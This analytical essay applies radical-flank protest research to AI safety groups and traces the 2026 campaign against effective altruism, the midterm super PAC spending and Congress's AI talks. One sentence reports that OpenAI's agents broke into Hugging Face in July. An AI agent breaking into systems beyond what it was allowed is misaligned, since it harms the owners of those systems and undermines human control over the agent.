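A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the rest. Researchers predict that it can affect the moderates in two opposite ways. It can make them look reasonable by contrast, so that officials and donors are more willing to work with them. Or the moderates can lose support because people judge the whole movement by its most extreme members. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, described both possibilities to Transformer and said violence in particular can leave an entire movement "tarnished".

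Her example of the helpful effect was Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate organisations won policy changes. Anton Leicht, the AI policy commentator who opposes a mass movement, expects AI safety to suffer the harmful effect. He thinks popular campaigning risks linking reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

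Herbert Haines tested the two predictions in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He collected the finances of seven American civil rights organisations for 1957 to 1970, from the cautious National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and looked at their income from outside supporters such as foundations, companies and the government. The moderates' outside income rose sharply in the later 1960s, when SNCC adopted the slogan "Black Power" and riots broke out in many cities, while SNCC's collapsed. If militancy had discredited the whole movement, the moderates' income should have fallen too. Haines concluded that white donors had become more willing to pay for moderate reform because they feared the alternative.

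Haines relies on a match in timing. Foundations and federal agencies were also putting more money into poverty and race relations in those years for other reasons, and he had no civil rights movement without radicals for comparison. Donors who give out of fear also need not like the recipient, so his result does not mean that the public thought better of the moderates.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined voters in the same decade and reached a much less encouraging conclusion. White voters in counties near nonviolent protests became more likely to vote Democratic, but the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968 had the opposite effect. To measure it, Wasow compared places where it rained, which had fewer riots, with drier places, because rain keeps people off the streets but is unrelated to their politics. He estimated that violent protest moved between 1.5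 and 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. The unrest that led donors to give more may therefore also have helped remove the movement's allies from the White House.

### Experiments on extreme tactics

Experiments can separate the effect of tactics from the other events of the 1960s. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. In all six, people supported the movement less when its protesters were extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. They considered the extreme behaviour immoral and identified less with the protesters, largely regardless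 of their own politics or earlier views on the issue. The dilemma is that extreme actions also attract the attention a movement needs.

Feinberg and Willer then worked with Brent Simpson to study how one faction of a movement affects another. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the movement's other faction varied and could have radical tactics, such as destroying property or using violence, or a radical agenda. When the other faction used radical tactics, people saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

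A common argument in AI politics is that a demand to ban superintelligence makes a law like SB 53 look modest. The experiments give this argument no support, at least for opinions of the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues did not test whether legislators bargain differently when someone else is asking for more.

Markus Ostarek, working with Simpson, Rogers and James Ozden, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, and to support it more. Its overall support rose only slightly, from about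 50 to 53 per cent. Because the whole country heard about the protests, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison, and other news in that fortnight could have contributed to the rise.

Real violence has had the opposite effect in at least one case. In May 2016, riots broke out in Barcelona over the eviction of squatters with links to the *indignados*, a large and mostly peaceful movement against austerity. Interviewers were halfway through a survey when the riots began, so Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza could compare responses from before and after in *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (2019). Support for the movement was about 12 percentage points lower afterwards, though it hardly changed among core supporters.

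### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they asked about different things.

| Study | What the radicals did | Whose support was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haines | Militant politics and riots, 1957–1970 | Moderate groups, by donors | Rose |
| Wasow | Riots, April 1968 | Democrats, by white voters | Fell |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Blockades, vandalism | The protesters' own movement and cause | Fell |
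| Simpson and colleagues | Property destruction, violence | A separate moderate group | Rose |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Disruption of a motorway | A separate moderate group | Rose slightly |
| Muñoz and Anduiza | Riots | The movement as a whole | Fell |

Support rose where researchers asked about a named moderate organisation, and fell where they asked about the movement, its cause or a political party. Both can happen at once, because someone can think better of Friends of the Earth than of Just Stop Oil and still be less inclined to vote for a party that seems to tolerate both.

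The kind of tactic matters too, but it doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Sitting on a motorway gantry endangers far fewer people than a riot, which may be why Just Stop Oil did Friends of the Earth no harm. Yet the radicals in Simpson and colleagues' experiments did worse things than Just Stop Oil, and the moderates still gained support.

A better explanation is that the participants in those experiments could easily tell the two factions apart, since the researchers had just described both. In Barcelona, people had to work out for themselves how the squatters were related to the *indignados*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violent act raises support for a moderate group by 4 points among people who can distinguish it from the radicals, and lowers it by 12 among people who can't. If *s* is the share who can, then

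net change = 4*s* − 12(1 − *s*) = 16*s* − 12

The moderate group gains only if *s* is above 0.75. If one person in five can tell the factions apart, the moderate group loses almost 9 points.

### Applying the research to AI safety

For AI safety groups, *s* is probably low. PauseAI was less than three years old when the firebomb hit Altman's gate, whereas Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century before Just Stop Oil appeared. PauseAI and Stop AI also have similar names, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" although he had only posted on its server. Elmore expects the public to learn the difference as AI becomes a bigger national issue, so that critics can no longer paint all the groups "with one brush". That may well happen, but it had not by April 2026.

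The firebombing also fits the research on radical flanks badly, because the contrast effect depends on a rival group that people can compare with the moderates. As far as anyone has shown, no organisation directed Moreno-Gama or defended what he allegedly did. The research applies more easily to Stop AI, whose blockades resemble Just Stop Oil's protests and might make PauseAI look sensible to the few people who follow both groups.

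Compared with a Washington think tank that wants safety tests, PauseAI is itself the radical flank. Going by Simpson and colleagues' results, its lawful marches shouldn't do much for the think tank's image, because the two groups differ mostly in agenda. The marches shouldn't do much harm either, unless an opponent persuades people that PauseAI is violent. FLI funds PauseAI, so an opponent who tied PauseAI to the attack could then bring up FLI, and after that the unions and churches that signed FLI's declaration.

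No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI safety groups, and the existing studies mostly measured public opinion. A congressional aide who deals with PauseAI and think tanks every week can tell them apart, so *s* is close to 1 for that aide. But the aide still has to consider how a photograph with Elmore would look to voters at home, who may not know the difference.

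## The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism and the midterm elections

Until September 2026, most people who used "effective altruism" (EA) as an insult in AI politics were investors, writers and rival activists. In the middle of that month, several of President Trump's officials and advisers used it that way within days of each other, seven weeks before the midterm elections. The label now had the backing of people in power, which Link and Phelan treat as a condition of stigma. If it could turn voters against AI safety or deprive its advocates of access to legislators, some sign of this should have appeared by the end of the year.

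### From a resignation to a White House memo

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but far fewer people noticed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 100 million views of Coxon's post within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million.

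Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, because most Americans had turned against data centres that February and March. He also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for how a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's huge audience is therefore no evidence that he was right. Better evidence came from colleagues such as Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. He publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

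The first political reactions came from both parties. Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate fight for the moratorium, called the risk "scary as hell". Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official and Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause in advanced AI development the day after Coxon resigned, as Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reports. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay asking for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The next day Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said the federal government should play "a much bigger role", according to CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*.

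Trump took the other side on 14 September. He told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax", and on social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. Scribner reports that in the same few days a Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner also reports that David Sacks, who had lost his White House post in March but still advised Trump, repeated his charge of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

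The memo about Amodei's ties to EA circulated in the White House the following week. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that the memo called the movement's ideology globalist and sectarian, and that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, likened the obsession with AI safety to Marxism.

Forlini interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before Congress could pass laws in response. The choice of target supports her interpretation, because Altman and Musk had endorsed Amodei's call within hours and neither is easily described as an effective altruist. By talking about EA, officials could respond to the warnings without explaining why the heads of three rival companies agreed with them.

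### The administration's case about China and growth

The administration also made a policy argument that does not depend on what effective altruists believe. It argued that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States will lose its lead in advanced AI, and with it the power to decide how the technology develops. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "China will overlap us" if the federal government and the states imposed rules, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*.

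The case also rests on economic growth. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market, and Forlini adds that the administration feared a slowdown could lower share prices. Supporters of rapid development also argue that delay would postpone AI's benefits to guard against a disaster that nobody has shown to be likely.

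Someone who shares the worry about China can still want limits on AI development at home, as Steve Bannon did. El-Sayed thought slower development was in everyone's interest. If there had to be a race, he thought the government should run it, as it ran the space programme.

The administration's own record also weakens its case. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. That spring, according to The Week's *AI*, the White House was also considering a formal government review of new models before release, partly because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed security officials. The administration evidently did not always consider oversight incompatible with competing against China.

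Many Americans accepted the argument about China without drawing Trump's conclusion. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people said the US must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop. These answers are hard to reconcile unless people expect China to slow down too, or considered the two questions separately.

### Whether the attacks changed opinion

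Forlini wrote on 23 September that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. She cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But one poll can't show growth, because that requires asking the same question before the attacks and again after they began.

Reuters and Ipsos did this. In August, 36 per cent of their respondents said AI was having a negative effect on society. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said so, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest figure since the question began in March, but the change is small enough to be chance. If the August sample was the same size, the margin of error for the difference is

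1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

which is more than the 3-point rise. So the poll gives no sign that the attacks made Americans as a whole less worried, and only weak support for the idea that they backfired.

An overall figure can also hide opposite movements in the two parties. The experiments on party cues suggest that some Republicans would follow Trump and some Democrats would move away from him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each party makes up 45 per cent of respondents, that concern falls by 5 points among Republicans and rises by 12 among Democrats, and that independents don't change:

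(0.45 × 12) − (0.45 × 5) ≈ +3 points

The total would then rise by the same 3 points that Reuters and Ipsos found, even though the attacks had worked on the people Trump was most likely to persuade. Poll results by party from before and after the attacks would show whether this happened, but no pollster seems to have reported them.

By late September, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious", against 29 per cent of Republicans. This 24-point gap may have been just as large in August. Democrats were already keener than Republicans on the idea of EA in 2025, long before the president had mentioned it. CBS News, polling in the same week, concluded that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that people's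 expectations about jobs mattered more. Both findings can be right, since CBS was summarising a whole set of questions and YouGov's figure counts only the most worried answer to one.

The polls below were each taken once. Their questions differ too much for anyone to read a trend from one row to the next.

| Poll (2026) | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Most want AI development slowed, very few want it stopped |
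| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | 55% call a slowdown a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | Same adults | 73% put safe development first, 23% put staying ahead of other countries first |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | Adults, by party | AI risks "very serious": Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| NBC exit poll, 3 November | Voters | Two-thirds think AI will do society more harm than good |

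Even a clear change between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls could have several causes. Coxon's warning, the companies' calls for a slower pace and Trump's reply all came within one week between the polls. In the September poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news about the companies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, before the August poll, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents over the summer, and these may have continued to affect opinion after that poll.

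The Democratic pollster David Shor tracked how much voters care about AI compared with other issues. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a newsletter by the AI safety advocate thezvi, quotes his finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week after Coxon's resignation as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The resignation is the most likely cause of the jump, though a president also draws attention to something by calling it a hoax. Isolating the effect of the attacks would have required showing them to a random half of a sample, and nobody appears to have done that.

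### Two super PACs and Alex Bores

Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with money from Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and favoured light federal regulation. Its rival, Public First, wanted stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

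The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First ended before the September attacks. Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge's count of federal records puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Spending alone can't explain the result, because the side that spent less won. The attacks on EA can't have caused it either, because they came three months later.

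Leading the Future lost support from two donors after its victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again. These are among the clearest cases in AI politics of supporters withdrawing from an organisation after public criticism, and this organisation was on the industry's side. Bores told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". He had an obvious reason to think so, but Leading the Future behaved as if it agreed. By late October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although its network had $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super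 PAC* (2026).

According to the same summary of Sledge's reporting, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If the allegation is true, the industry was concealing its spending while its allies accused EA-funded groups of doing the same.

EA also had some connection to the money on the other side. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had made 302 direct donations to campaigns by the end of March, totalling more than $880,000, and that their favourites included Bores and Scott Wiener. It suggested that EA's habit of giving where money does most good may partly explain these donations. Federal records list refunds, so researchers could count them as McDonnell and Werner did, but nobody seems to have checked how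 many candidates returned such gifts after September.

### The results in November

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Each super PAC claimed success.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
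| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate, 85 per cent against 59, mostly because many of its candidates held safe seats. It did worse when it took risks. On 16 September the group announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states that included South Carolina, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. South Carolina's Darline Graham was the industry's largest bet of the autumn, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Estimates of the spending on her behalf range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. She lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The group also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but endorsed state AI rules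 that its funders opposed.

Public First's winners included two candidates who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Wiener of California. Critics had tied Wiener to EA since 2024, but he ran in San Francisco, where an attack from Trump's officials was unlikely to do a Democrat much harm. The result in Utah is more informative. Celeste Maloy, a Republican who had proposed a bill on AI and nuclear risks, accepted Public First's support and kept her seat, so the group's connection to Amodei did not prevent a Republican from winning in a conservative state. Public First also backed several other Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, but so did many Republicans it did not support.

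El-Sayed had some of the boldest AI policies of any Senate candidate. In June, just after Bores's defeat, he proposed that elected or publicly appointed members hold most of the board seats at leading AI companies. When The New Republic asked whether he feared retaliation from the industry's super PACs, he dismissed the question (*A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*). By September he was telling students that AI was "the big existential risk of our moment", according to WKAR's *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (2026). In October he also proposed a ban on AI systems that improve themselves and a federal agency with the power to shut models down.

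El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers, a Republican former congressman, by about 7 points. But his campaign was mainly about universal health care, money in politics and Israel, as AP's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race* shows. Rogers had to defend Trump's record on rising prices and tariffs. He had also endorsed a pause on data centres, so voters who disliked data centres didn't have to choose El-Sayed.

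El-Sayed's opponents attacked his religion and his criticism of Israel rather than relying on the doomer label, and Trump repeatedly called him a "jihadist". He won even though about half of Michigan's voters thought his views too extreme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *El-Sayed says Michigan rejected ‘hateful, spiteful campaign’ after months of Republican attacks* (2026). His victory shows that a candidate could call for a pause in AI and win a swing state in a good year for Democrats, but not that the call won him votes.

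In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters in 43 cities also chose to restrict data centres, and Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin campaigned on the subject and won. Their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, jobs and the power of large companies, which an attack on EA does not address. Jon Ossoff, who was re-elected to the Senate in Georgia, was an exception and mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech.

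### The White House accord and the Senate bill

At the end of September, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord on AI with six company leaders: Altman, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Amodei, whose ties to EA the White House memo had just catalogued. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. Outside scrutiny was among the things Amodei had asked for in his essay, so the EA label had not stopped him from joining the accord or kept one of his ideas out of it.

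The accord is voluntary, however, and Trump presented it as "self-policing". It let him respond to public concern without binding anyone, and gave critics of a federal law a reason to wait.

A small group of senators, including Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had been trying to write such a law. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), one idea was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a duty of care, meaning that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

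Senators were already divided over the bipartisan AI safety bill when Trump and the Defense Department began their attacks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were again divided over how far it should go. The attacks began three to four days after that. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

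The attacks therefore can't have started the disagreement, which was about the content of the bill. They may have made it harder to resolve, since a Republican who compromised would now be defying the president. But the leading Republicans in the talks did not adopt Trump's language. Thune said on 23 September, "I do think that the threats are real," and told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that Trump was "not really dug in" against safeguards. After the election, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Both men could have dismissed the subject as an EA obsession without harming themselves.

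Advocates' access to Congress seems to have improved over the same weeks. Nate Soares, who fits the "doomer" label because he warns of extinction, had arranged to see one member of Congress in September. He told the magazine Intelligencer, as quoted by thezvi, that about six came through the room "frantically asking a bunch of questions". This is Soares's account of his own success, and Democrats were the keenest to meet advocates. But in November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, apparently without fearing the word "safety". One of its three chairs, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is a Republican.

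Congress had still not passed a federal AI safety law by early December, and the Senate group does not appear to have introduced its bill. The election had changed who would write the next bill, and Democrats were discussing a special committee on AI, though some of their committee leaders disliked the idea. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China gave both parties another reason to distrust the industry. With 56 seats, Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate. If the attacks on EA have made Republicans warier in private, the effect would show in those votes.

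### How effective altruists responded

Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it, told AFP in November that the scrutiny was a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He conceded that the movement's ideas were strange enough that people could misunderstand them in good faith, and said it could better explain how it handles hard trade-offs. He also said it was wrong to equate EA with AI safety, since global health and development had received much more of the movement's money for years.

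Peter Singer made a similar defence in newspapers. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he recalls mistaking the Defense Department's slogan for satire and asks how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the organisations it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

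Openness was probably the movement's best choice. Concealment was pointless once the Defense Department had named the movement, and changing its name would have looked evasive. McDonnell and Werner's results also suggest that good works can protect a reputation under attack. But distributing malaria nets doesn't address the administration's complaint, which was about AI, China and growth. Singer's article could improve a reader's opinion of EA's charities without changing their opinion of its influence on AI policy.

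Trump's attacks did not win the movement allies on the left either. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) mocked the White House for the quarrel but argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified their hoarding of wealth. A union or progressive group that accepted this view would have reason to avoid the movement whatever Trump said.

It is too early to say whether the explanations have worked, since no pollster seems to have asked the public about EA since the attacks. Nobody can speak for the whole movement. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks this is good, but admitted to AFP that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The Centre for Effective Altruism can be candid about itself but can't make an AI safety group with an EA grant do the same.
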